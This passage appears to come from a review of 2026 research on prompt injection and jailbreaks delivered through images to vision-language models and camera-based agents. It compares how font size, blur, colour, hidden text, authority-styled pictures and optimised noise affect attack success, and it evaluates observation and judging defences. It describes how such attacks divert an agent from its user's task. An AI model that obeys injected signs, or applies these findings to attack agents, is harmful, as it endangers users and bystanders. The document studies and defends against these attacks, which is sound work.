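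*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of this kind from October 2026, shows no consistent rise or fall in vulnerability as models improve. The attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. In the Claude family, it was 18.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest OpenAI model was the least vulnerable of the three, as the smart-glasses results would suggest, but later training also seems to have reduced vulnerability.

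Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on the benchmark is also a clear example of the competence problem. Its rate was just 3.2%, but its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. The paper warns against reading that figure as robustness, since an agent cannot fall for an instruction if it never gets far enough to act on it.

The results in *Climbing the Hill* (2026) suggest that larger models are more robust, contrary to the pattern in the smart-glasses study. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most robust model in its family and costs considerably more to query than GPT-5.6 Terra, although price is only a rough guide to size. An automated attacker trained against Terra succeeded on 7.3% of tasks within ten attempts when used on Sol without further training.

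The 7.3% figure probably makes Sol look more resistant than it is. Training the attacker against Terra raised its success rate on Terra within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the training on Sol, and they do not present the 7.3% as a measure of how well Sol would resist an attacker trained against it.

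## Experiments that vary the image and keep the words fixed

Wording alone can determine whether an attack succeeds, so experiments can isolate the effect of a sign's appearance only by keeping its words the same. Several experiments from 2026 do this, changing only the words' size, colour or sharpness, or whether the model receives them as typed text or as a picture.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a public test set for AI safety. They gave each request to four models both as typed text and as an image of the text. The images were white squares 1,024 pixels wide, with black letters in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The researchers also rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded the images with 20-pixel letters. GPT-4o judged whether each response gave any information that could help with the request.

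These are *jailbreaks*, attempts to make a model carry out a request that its safety training should lead it to refuse. The typed prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image, and the model had no other task. The results therefore show how well the models could read the request and how readily they complied, but not whether a robot would abandon a task from its owner to follow a note on a wall.

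### The font-size threshold

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

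The ASR rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then flattens. The rise happens at slightly different sizes for different models. At 8 pixels, Mistral had reached 90% of its highest image ASR and Qwen3-VL 85%, while GPT-4o and Claude had reached less than half of theirs. Small differences on the flat part mean little, because the paper reports results for the plain 20-pixel images twice, and Qwen3-VL's ASR is 48.2% in one place and 43.4% in the other.

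Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the ASR at 6 pixels as near zero, which is true of GPT-4o and Claude but not of the other two models. Qwen3-VL's ASR at 6 pixels was still half its peak. It may read tiny print better than the others, or the lenient judge may have given it credit for general remarks about a topic it had only partly made out.

The threshold also appears without an attack. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) presents harmless questions as images, and very small fonts reduce accuracy, while enlarging the letters stops helping beyond a certain size.

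For an agent with a camera, a threshold in pixels is also a threshold in distance. Letters of height *H* at distance *D* appear in the image at a height of roughly

$$s = \frac{fH}{D}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 800 pixels, letters 5 centimetres tall would be 6 pixels high at 6.7 metres and 10 pixels high at 4 metres. In this hypothetical case, a robot that rolled less than three metres closer would go through most of the steep part of the curve, and coming closer still would make little difference. The real distances would depend on the font, the lighting and how far the harness shrinks each frame before the model receives it.

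#### Blur, rotation and contrast

Changes that left 20-pixel text easy to read had little effect on attack success rate (ASR). Halving the contrast changed no model's ASR by more than about three percentage points, and neither white letters on black nor a grey background changed it by more than about two. Heavy blur cut ASR from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral and from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude, which left Claude below GPT-4o (2.7%).

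Tilting the text roughly halved Claude's rate, from 18.0% to 8.3% at 30 degrees and 9.2% at 90 degrees. Mistral's rate fell by much the same proportion. The paper says that rotation greatly affected Mistral and Qwen3-VL but left GPT-4o and Claude relatively stable, which is inconsistent with Claude's results. Only GPT-4o held roughly steady, and its rate was just 6.0% before the text was rotated.

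#### When unreadable text becomes readable

Two of the same researchers, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), later examined why the attacks failed in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. They selected 50 requests that had worked on GPT-4o as typed text but failed as degraded images. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o reported that it could not read the text in 35 of the 50 cases, and it refused in 10. They then altered the images so that the model could read more of the words. Reading failures fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

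For GPT-4o, legibility was necessary for an attack to succeed but far from sufficient. The model had complied with all 50 requests in typed form, so many of the new refusals must have been related to the change from text to image or to the alteration itself. For Claude, by contrast, the same kind of alteration to heavily blurred images reduced empty responses from 39 to 14 and produced 14 successful attacks out of 50.

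### What embedding distance can and cannot explain

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a measurement that would predict how well a given image works. They used two embedding models, which convert a text or an image into a list of numbers so that items with similar content get similar lists. For a request *p* and its image *I*, they scaled both lists to length 1 and took the distance between them:

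$$d(p, I) = \left\lVert \frac{\mathrm{ImgEnc}(I)}{\lVert \mathrm{ImgEnc}(I) \rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{TxtEnc}(p)}{\lVert \mathrm{TxtEnc}(p) \rVert} \right\rVert_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are unrelated. With JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, larger print matched its own text more closely. The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, so cosine similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41.

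Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and ASR ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Most of this correlation comes from the two smallest sizes. The last column below shows the correlation recalculated without them, which is not in the paper.

| Target model | JinaCLIP, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10 pixels and up |
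|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.84 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | −0.81 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.90 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.93 | −0.6 |

Once the models can read the text, a smaller distance no longer goes with a higher ASR, except perhaps for Qwen3-VL. The distance mostly separates barely readable text from readable text.

The distance also cannot explain why models differ, because it depends only on the request, the image and the embedding model, and so is identical for all four targets. Yet at 20 pixels the ASR ranged from 7.7% for GPT-4o to 73.8% for Mistral. Differences in legibility probably don't explain that gap either, because the ASR of both models had levelled off by that size. If GPT-4o had still been misreading the text at 20 pixels, larger letters should have raised its ASR.

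The distance also doesn't reliably predict which requests will succeed. When the paper's requests are grouped by the method that produced them, one group with an average distance of 1.07 never succeeded against GPT-4o at 20 pixels, while another at 1.12 succeeded in 38.4% of cases. The follow-up study tested cause and effect more directly, using alterations designed to shrink the distance. For Mistral, these alterations lowered the ASR on three of the five kinds of degraded image. On images with blur, noise and low contrast combined, it fell from 86% to 74%.

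### The same words, typed and pictured

A simple ratio shows how much of an attack's force survives the change from typed text to an image:

$$R = \frac{\text{ASR with the words in an image}}{\text{ASR with the same words typed}}$$

Taking each model's best font size, *R* is about 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.89 for Mistral-Large-3 and 0.99 for Qwen3-VL-4B. (The ratios are not in the paper. Choosing the best of twelve sizes flatters the image a little, and Claude's ratio at 20 pixels is 0.35.)

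A model rarely misreads typed text, so *R* is roughly the product of how often the model reads the image correctly and how likely it is to act on words it has read in an image, relative to the same words typed. When the model reads images almost perfectly, *R* measures only the second factor. A higher *R* does not mean that a model is more vulnerable. Qwen3-VL has a higher ratio than Mistral, but the attacks worked far more often on Mistral, both as images and as typed text.

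*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios for newer models in a setting much closer to an agent's, along with a separate reading test. In its document test, the user asks for a summary and the answers to three questions. The document, given to the model as either text or an image, contains an injected instruction to call an unrelated software tool. A second test, AgentDojo, places the instruction in something the agent retrieves while doing a job such as banking. The table omits four of the ten models because their typed ASR was below 18% in both tests, too low to give a reliable ratio.

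| Model | Document test, typed → image | *R* | AgentDojo, typed → image | *R* | Words transcribed from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 0.00 | 29.2% → 7.7% | 0.26 | 99.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 0.09 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 0.46 | 90.0% → 49.2% | 0.55 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 0.56 | 83.1% → 41.5% | 0.50 | 100.0% |
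| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 0.61 | 60.8% → 22.3% | 0.37 | 99.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% → 64.3% | 0.64 | 32.3% → 23.8% | 0.74 | 99.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 transcribed images equally well, but GPT-5.4 mini never followed the pictured instruction, while Grok 4.3 followed it in almost two-thirds of cases. GPT-5.4 mini was plainly reading the documents, because it answered all the user's questions about them correctly. The authority explanation predicts this difference between the models, but the capability explanation does not easily account for it.

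Small misreadings matter somewhat in AgentDojo, where one wrong digit in an account number makes an attack fail. When Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts with wrong details as successes, GPT-5.4 mini's ASR with images rose from 7.7% to 12.3%, still well below the 32.3% for typed text counted the same way.

Like Chen and colleagues, they suspect that instructions in images work less well because models get little training on them. To test this, they trained three open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions presented as images. The attack success rate for instructions in images rose by 13 to 19 points, although the training included no attacks and left the vision encoder unchanged. They did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the rise could come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions of any kind.

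The ratio also changes with the attacker's effort. The researchers pooled attacks from two automated systems and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, and ran them on a set of banking jobs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then failed in 97.8% of cases with images and 100.0% with text, so it lost almost all of its protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept most of its protection, failing in 9.5% of cases with images and 97.6% with text. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 11.9% of cases with images and 14.3% with text, a high ratio (0.83) for one of the most robust models in the test.

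### Colour, surroundings and concealment

The test that best isolates models' response to appearance contains no attack. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four older open models images of 100 short sentences, each containing both praise and criticism, and asked whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Each sentence appeared in one all-black version and 36 versions with either the positive or the negative words in colour. The researchers scored the answers as +1, 0 or −1 and compared the average scores for the coloured versions with those for the black text.

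The average score differed between the most and least favourable colourings by 0.90 for Qwen2-VL-7B, 0.52 for IDEFICS2-8B, and only 0.12 and 0.04 for two versions of LLaVA. Qwen's score rose most when the positive words were green or blue and fell most when the negative words were red. A similar effect might explain why the driving agent tested by Burbano and colleagues obeyed a word in some colours but not in others.

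But each model's sensitivity also depended on the text. With longer texts that put all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, the range rose to 0.78 for IDEFICS2 and fell to zero for Qwen, whose answers now matched whichever half came last.

Ide and colleagues tested legibility separately by asking each model to read single grey words on white. Accuracy rose from low to high over a narrow range of contrast, and where this range fell depended on the model and the font size. Two models can therefore differ sharply in how well they read a faint sign but read a slightly darker one equally well. This narrow range also explains how halving the contrast of 20-pixel black text could make so little difference in the jailbreak study, if the reduced contrast was still above the range.

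The text's surroundings can also matter. Zhang and colleagues placed the same injected text on a plain white page, on a mock page of search results and on a drawing of a blackboard. The search page lowered the ASR by 6 to 8 points for Qwen3.6-plus, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers suggest that a familiar kind of page may lead a model to treat the words as content rather than a command, but they didn't separate this effect from those of other changes in the picture.

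#### Text that people are not meant to notice

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied text hidden in ordinary photographs. They tested only GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, and sent each photograph with no typed prompt. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the picture.

With large, bright text, twelve wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials. The researchers also tried eight of the best wordings at five smaller sizes. The attack success rate rose with size, from 0% to 1%, 10%, 27% and 38%. They treat the largest of these five sizes as a threshold, but the rate was still rising at that size and all eight wordings had succeeded at least 90% of the time in larger text, so the five sizes seem to cover only part of the increase.

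Three ways of blending the text into its background reached attack success rates (ASRs) of at most 10%, 25% and 64%. In the most successful of the three, the ASR rose from 18% to 64% as the text stood out more, with the wording held constant. But changing only the wording, with the colour and position fixed, raised it from 41% to 64%, so the words mattered too. Hiding a sign from people also largely hides it from the model. Nagaraja and colleagues did not ask GPT-4-turbo to transcribe the hidden text, so they can't say how many attacks failed because the model didn't read it.

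### Sensitivity profiles of sixteen models

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests a much larger group of models and compares the effect of appearance with that of other factors. It combines 272 harmful requests with six kinds of phrasing (such as a story or an academic analysis), five kinds of accompanying picture, and two *carriers* (typed text or text in an image). Each of the sixteen models received every combination, for a total of 16,320 trials per model. Like the font-size study, this is a jailbreak test in which the model has no other task.

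For each model, the researchers measured how far the ASR moved between the most and least successful phrasing, picture and carrier. These are the figures, in percentage points, for seven of the sixteen:

| Model | Average ASR | Range by phrasing | Range by picture | Range by carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
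| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8% | 44.3 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |

K-means, a clustering algorithm, used such ranges to sort the sixteen models into four profiles: prompt-dominant, visual-responsive, carrier-sensitive and low-variation. The labels are useful descriptions, but K-means returns as many groups as its user requests, so they are weak evidence that four distinct types exist. Low variation can also result from low vulnerability. GPT-5's average was only 2.2%, so it had little room to fall.

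The differences between models were larger than most of the visual effects. Average ASR ranged from 2.2% to 78.4% across the sixteen models. Since the carrier has only two settings, it is fairer to compare its effect with the difference between two models than with the full range. Two models picked at random differed by 25 points on average, whereas changing the carrier changed a single model's ASR by 13 (neither average is in the paper). Phrasing had a much larger effect, with a typical range of almost 60 points within one model.

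Across all models, typed requests succeeded in 50.7% of trials and pictured requests in 40.6%. Excluding trials in which the model misread or misunderstood the request changed these rates to 50.9% and 42.3%. These errors therefore accounted for only about 15% of the gap, which fits the evidence that the models read the pictured words but acted on them less often than on typed ones.

One result conflicts with the font-size study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less than half as often when a request came as an image rather than as text. Here the difference was only 0.8 points. This may be because Wang and colleagues used different requests and a stricter judge, or because their typed requests also came with a picture, so they never compared text alone with an image.

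The accompanying picture affected the ASR even when the request stayed the same. The ASR was 34.8% with no picture, at most 37.0% with a blank image, random noise or a nature scene, and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document. This resembles the result for the notes on the fruit-sorting table, which worked when they were attributed to someone in charge. But on Gemini 3 Flash, the authorisation document worked least well of the five relevant pictures.

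### Which part of visual sensitivity each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What changed | Part of visual sensitivity | Separate reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Size, blur, rotation | Mainly legibility | No |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Size, contrast with background | Legibility and response to appearance, mixed | No |
| Ide and colleagues | Colour of words | Response to appearance | For contrast only |
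| Zhang and colleagues, page styles | Surroundings of the text | Response to appearance | Plain style only |
| Zhang and colleagues, typed or pictured | Carrier | Adoption of pictured instructions | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Carrier | Adoption of pictured instructions | Misread cases removed |

None of these experiments measures image reliance, which would require an image and a prompt that the model cannot both follow. In the font-size study, the prompt told the model to obey the image, and GPT-4-turbo received no prompt to disobey. Even in the document test, a model could both answer the user's questions and make the attacker's tool call.

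## Experiments that set a sign against the user's instruction

Chang and colleagues studied conflicts between a sign in the picture and the user's typed instruction, and called the problem *trust boundary confusion*. In conventional software, a trust boundary separates a system's own commands from outside data. A model that plans from camera images has no such boundary, so when a sign contradicts the user, it cannot reliably tell which to follow.

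### Two agents and seven models

Chang and colleagues tested an image-editing agent and a household agent. The first turns a request, such as changing someone's hair colour, into a short program of editing steps. The second turns a request, such as putting a credit card on a shelf, into a sequence of actions like grabbing, opening and placing. The user typed one instruction, and the researchers overlaid another on the picture in plain white letters.

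The misleading signs added a harmful step, set a new goal or replaced the task with a different kind of task. The helpful signs in the editing tests were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture, while those for the household agent were warnings, such as one that the microwave was out of use. To limit costs, the researchers ran 250 of 2,500 possible editing conflicts, drawn from 50 pictures, and 100 of 400 household conflicts, drawn from 25 pictures.

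They scored each plan by whether it was closer to the sign's goal or to the user's. In outline:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{sim}(\text{plan},\ \text{sign's goal}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{plan},\ \text{user's goal})$$

The similarity measures compare the plans' step order, shared words and overall meaning. A sign counts as successful whenever Δ is above zero, which is a lenient standard. Suppose the user wants a card on the shelf, the sign says to put it in the bin, and the agent plans to put it in a drawer. That plan obeys neither instruction, but it counts as a success for the sign if it is slightly more similar to the bin plan than to the shelf plan. The same standard can also overstate how well a model responds to helpful signs.

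GPT-4o followed 65.0% of helpful signs and 8.0% of misleading ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45.3% and 5.5%. The other five models followed fewer than 10% of helpful signs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that followed misleading signs (11.5%) more often than helpful ones (9.3%). These averages seem to come from the editing agent, because GPT-4o's results under the defences match its editing results elsewhere in the paper. They are also somewhat unstable, since GPT-4o's rate for plain helpful signs is 65.0% in one table and 55.9% in another.

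### "Modality laziness"

Chang and colleagues use the term *modality laziness* for models that can read a sign but plan from the typed instruction alone. Most of these seven models could read the signs. GPT-5, the clearest case of modality laziness, read the text well but followed 3.7% of helpful signs and no misleading ones.

The term suggests a fault, which is fair when the sign says that a road is closed, but when the sign is a trap, the user wants the same behaviour. The term also suggests a cause that the experiment did not establish. A model may overlook the sign while planning, or it may notice the sign but put the user first because it was trained to, and the resulting plan would be the same in both cases.

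Chang and colleagues also conclude that as perception improves, models respond more to both helpful and misleading signs. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two response rates is 0.50 (95% interval about −0.41 to 0.91; this calculation is not in the paper), so the data are compatible with no relationship. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim about perception, because it read signs well but responded to almost none of them.

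There is some better evidence from within a single model that the rates of following misleading and helpful signs often move together, though not always. Adding a warning label to the signs raised GPT-4o's rate from 7.8% to 18.7% for misleading signs and from 55.9% to 65.0% for helpful ones. But a different combination of phrases raised the misleading rate to 28.7% and lowered the helpful rate to 53.3%.

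### Noise that controls one model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed only 1.5% of misleading signs and 2.0% of helpful ones, and its rate stayed below 6% when the signs were reworded. To test whether the model was actually robust, Chang and colleagues replaced the signs with faint noise across the whole picture. They used the model's weights to calculate the noise that would make a chosen plan its most likely output.

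The optimised noise produced the misleading plan in 94.2% of cases and the helpful one in 98.3%, compared with under 3% for random noise. An image can therefore override the user's typed instruction in this model, so its resistance to plain signs doesn't extend to all images. However, the noise contains no words and forces a plan without the model having to read and follow an instruction, so the result doesn't show that a better sign would work.

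Noise optimised for Qwen had little effect on other models, succeeding in at most 14.2% of cases on InternVL3-8B and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues argue that this confirms modality laziness, with models falling back on the typed instruction unless the noise fits them exactly. GPT-4o's result counts against that reading, because the noise failed even though GPT-4o followed most helpful signs and so was not "lazy". A simpler explanation is that the noise exploits details of one model's weights. Even on Qwen, JPEG compression cut its success from 94.2% to 3.6%.

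### Agents that read the scene and judge it

The most informative results come from a defence built from extra calls to the same model. An *observation agent* lists any text or symbols in the picture that might matter. A *judging agent* then classifies the sign as helpful (a legitimate constraint) or misleading (a diversion). If the sign is classified as helpful, the planner works from it and never sees the user's instruction; otherwise, the planner is told to disregard the sign.

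Each cell below gives the share of misleading signs followed, then the share of helpful signs followed.

| Model | Neither agent | Observation only | Judging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 1.8% / 97.0% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 2.9% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.7% / 100.0% |
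| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 1.7% | 3.1% / 70.7% | 0.7% / 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 2.3% / 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 38.0% |

With the observation agent alone, six of the seven models followed misleading signs more often than they did without it. The paper's claim that the agent alone moderately suppresses misleading behaviour is therefore true only of GPT-4o. The increases for Gemini and Claude are too large to be chance. The other changes, including GPT-4o's decrease, are small. If the 250 editing conflicts were spread evenly over the five kinds of sign, about 150 of them were misleading, and each of these small changes amounts to between four and nine cases.

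The observation agent raised both of Claude's rates to almost 30%, so Claude followed more signs but got no better at telling them apart. Signal-detection theory separates how readily a model follows signs from how well it distinguishes between them, but a single attack success rate (ASR) combines the two.

#### Why transcribing a sign changes the plan

The large effect of transcription on Gemini and Claude is puzzling if they could already read the signs. Perhaps they read well when asked to but often miss the text while planning. A transcription test would then overstate the reading rate in the four-stage formula, because that rate should describe what the model reads during the task.

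Another possibility is that the model gave the words more weight once they became typed text. The observation agent turns images into text. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, converting typed documents into images, and propose this as a defence. Chang and colleagues similarly warn, based on their own results, that one type of sign remains a threat because it acts as a text injection once transcribed.

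The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the observation agent both draws attention to the sign and changes its form. A version that only told the planner to look at the text in the corner, leaving the words as pixels, would help separate them.

The judging agent provides clearer evidence about the two stages, reading and adoption. Used alone, without a transcription step, it raised the share of helpful signs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed from 2.0% to 70.7%, and the share for GPT-5 from 3.7% to 66.0%. Because the weights and pictures stayed the same, both models must already have been able to read most of these signs, and their low starting rates must have come from how they used the text when planning. A model can therefore read a sign without following it, and adding a single question can greatly change how often it follows signs.

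Judging alone didn't work for Gemini, InternVL and DeepSeek, whose judges classified only 60% to 62% of signs correctly. A judge that called every sign misleading would score 60% if three-fifths of the signs were misleading, as the five kinds of sign suggest. Consistent with this, the rate at which these agents followed helpful signs fell to between 0.1% and 4.0%.

With both agents in place, each of the seven models followed at most 3.3% of misleading signs, and six followed at least 90% of helpful ones. The harness removes or overrules whichever instruction the judge rejects before planning starts, so these rates mostly measure how well the judge sorts the signs. The researchers also wrote separate rules for the judge in each application, and rules that cover copyright notices may not cover an unanticipated sign. The defence needs three model calls instead of one, and the added delay could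 matter in a moving vehicle.

### Rival defences and physical trials

Chang and colleagues compared this scheme with other defences on GPT-4o's editing agent, using seven wordings of the signs. A filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading signs but also all the helpful ones. It therefore has the same drawback as painting over the text in a photograph. The other results varied with the wording:

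| Defence | Misleading signs followed | Helpful signs followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 29% | 17% to 65% |
| Filter | 0% | 0% |
| Conventional text-recognition software | 1% to 5% | 24% to 36% |
| Extraction by a VLM | 2% to 14% | 65% to 78% |
| Observation and judging agents | 1% to 5% | 81% to 100% |

The ranking was different for optimised noise. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth lowered misleading compliance on Qwen to between 3% and 8%, but the two agents left it at 34% to 56%, since looking for written instructions is of limited use against an attack that contains no writing.

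The physical trials are single demonstrations without success rates. In one, a user asked a robot arm running on GPT-4o to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the arm's planner ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another, words on a nearby artwork made the planner refuse a legitimate request. The two-agent scheme corrected both mistakes. The driving trials used edited street photographs. These cases show that such failures can happen with real objects or realistic scenes, but they don't establish how often.

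In a drone example, the user asked for a safe roof to land on, and a sign described a roof with people on it as safe. A Qwen model chose that roof, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B had ignored nearly every sign in the editing tests. The sign may have worked here because it gave a false answer to the user's question instead of competing with the request.

### Why a small model can ignore one sign and obey another

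Small models tend to follow the user when a sign in the image tells them to do something else. In Chang and colleagues' tests without extra agents, the 7B and 8B models followed at most 5% of signs. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, where the user had asked a question about the photograph, the LLaVA-1.6 models from 7B to 34B almost never followed the printed sentence. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B complied with almost half of the harmful requests that Balakrishnan and colleagues put into images, but their typed prompt told the model to follow the image and set no other task, so obeying the image was also obeying the user.

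These comparisons involve different models and requests. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same six models with and without conflicting instructions. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single response could satisfy, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The models nearly always followed an instruction given alone, whether it was typed or shown in an image.

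When the typed instruction conflicted with one in the picture, models usually followed the typed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely. The figure of 300 is imprecise because, with 420 trials per model, it implies that Kimi followed the picture only about once. The general pattern held whichever input came first.

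Injected instructions also succeed less often when spoken. Zhang and colleagues converted documents containing injected instructions into speech and played them to two models. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to vision, such as difficulty reading small print.

A model can therefore obey pictured instructions nearly every time when it has no competing instruction, but almost never when it has one. An ASR measured without a competing instruction is weak evidence of how often a robot that already has a task would obey a sign.

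### Pictures as evidence

The drone followed a sign worded as a statement of fact. Other studies test how models handle conflicting facts, usually by pairing a picture with a typed passage that contradicts it. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tend to go with the passage over the picture, a tendency it called "blind faith in text", and that open models do this more than proprietary ones.

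Believing the text more often does not prove that a model gives text more weight, because the text may simply be clearer. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) distinguished a model's relative uncertainty about each source from its inherent preference for one of them. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned a similar distinction into an equation:

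$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here *s* is the log odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the picture's, so a positive value favours the text. The term π₀ is the value of *s* when the model is given only the question. The terms *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> are the shifts from π₀ when the text and the picture are each presented alone, and β<sub>T</sub> and β<sub>V</sub> are the weights on these shifts when the model is given both. Legibility affects *e*<sub>V</sub>, and the ratio of the weights directly measures image reliance.

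Barua and colleagues tested four open models on 2,765 conflicts while blurring the pictures and scrambling words in the passages. They fitted the equation's weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences in new cases where both could be. The equation explained from 69% of the variation (Gemma3-4B) to 86% (GLM-4.6V-Flash). A rule that the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse, so these models seem to blend the two sources.

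With clean inputs, the passage always supplied stronger evidence than the picture, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer and the model has to work out the picture's. For Qwen3.5-4B on scanned documents, the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the image evidence, but the model gave text only 0.66 times the weight it gave images. Multiplying the two gives 0.95, a slight advantage for the picture. On photographs of real-world scenes, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong and the relative weight on text was 0.675, which gives 1.94 and favours the text. The model gave images more weight in both cases, but someone who counted only its answers might have concluded that its preference had reversed.

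#### Why a slightly blurred picture can lose the argument

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that degrading an image lowers accuracy gradually when the model has only the image, but causes a sharp switch to the text's answer when a contradictory passage is present. The equation can account for both results. Suppose the weights are equal, the question alone favours neither answer, the text evidence is +3 and the image evidence is −4. The total is −1, which gives the image's answer a probability of 73%. Blur then weakens the image evidence to −2. With the image alone, the probability of the image's answer falls only from 98% to 88%. With the passage present, the total becomes +1 and the probability falls from 73% to 27%.

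If the same arithmetic applies to instructions, a sign that contradicts the user will stop influencing the model while it is still close enough to read. Barua and colleagues tested only statements of fact, so this remains a prediction. They also measured the probabilities of two given answers rather than what the models would write freely, although a check found that the two methods largely agreed.

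#### Believing an image without taking orders from it

A model that gives a lot of weight to images will not necessarily obey signs. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, as typed text or as an image of the same text. The models were slightly more likely to accept the evidence as an image, especially the proprietary ones, although LLaVA models strongly favoured typed text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, all six models followed instructions less often when they came as an image than when they were typed. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but they suggest that models may accept facts from an image more readily than they follow instructions from one. If so, tests that use only commands will underestimate the danger of false statements such as the one on the roof.

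The order of the inputs complicates all such measurements. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) examines how much of the apparent reliance on text is due to the text's position, and notes that many benchmarks use only one fixed layout. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* also found that order mattered when a model received evidence in both forms. Barua and colleagues cite *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) as an example of models leaning towards vision rather than text when text, pictures and sounds each suggest a different answer.

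### Training models to rank instructions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of pictured instructions to *instruction tuning*, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what it is asked, mostly with typed examples. They compared four open models before and after this stage. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ASR rose from 2.4% to 69.0% for typed injections, but only from zero to 4.8% for pictured ones. They conclude that the gap is largely absent before tuning. InternVL3.5-38B is an exception, because its untuned version already followed 50.0% of typed injections and 2.4% of pictured ones.

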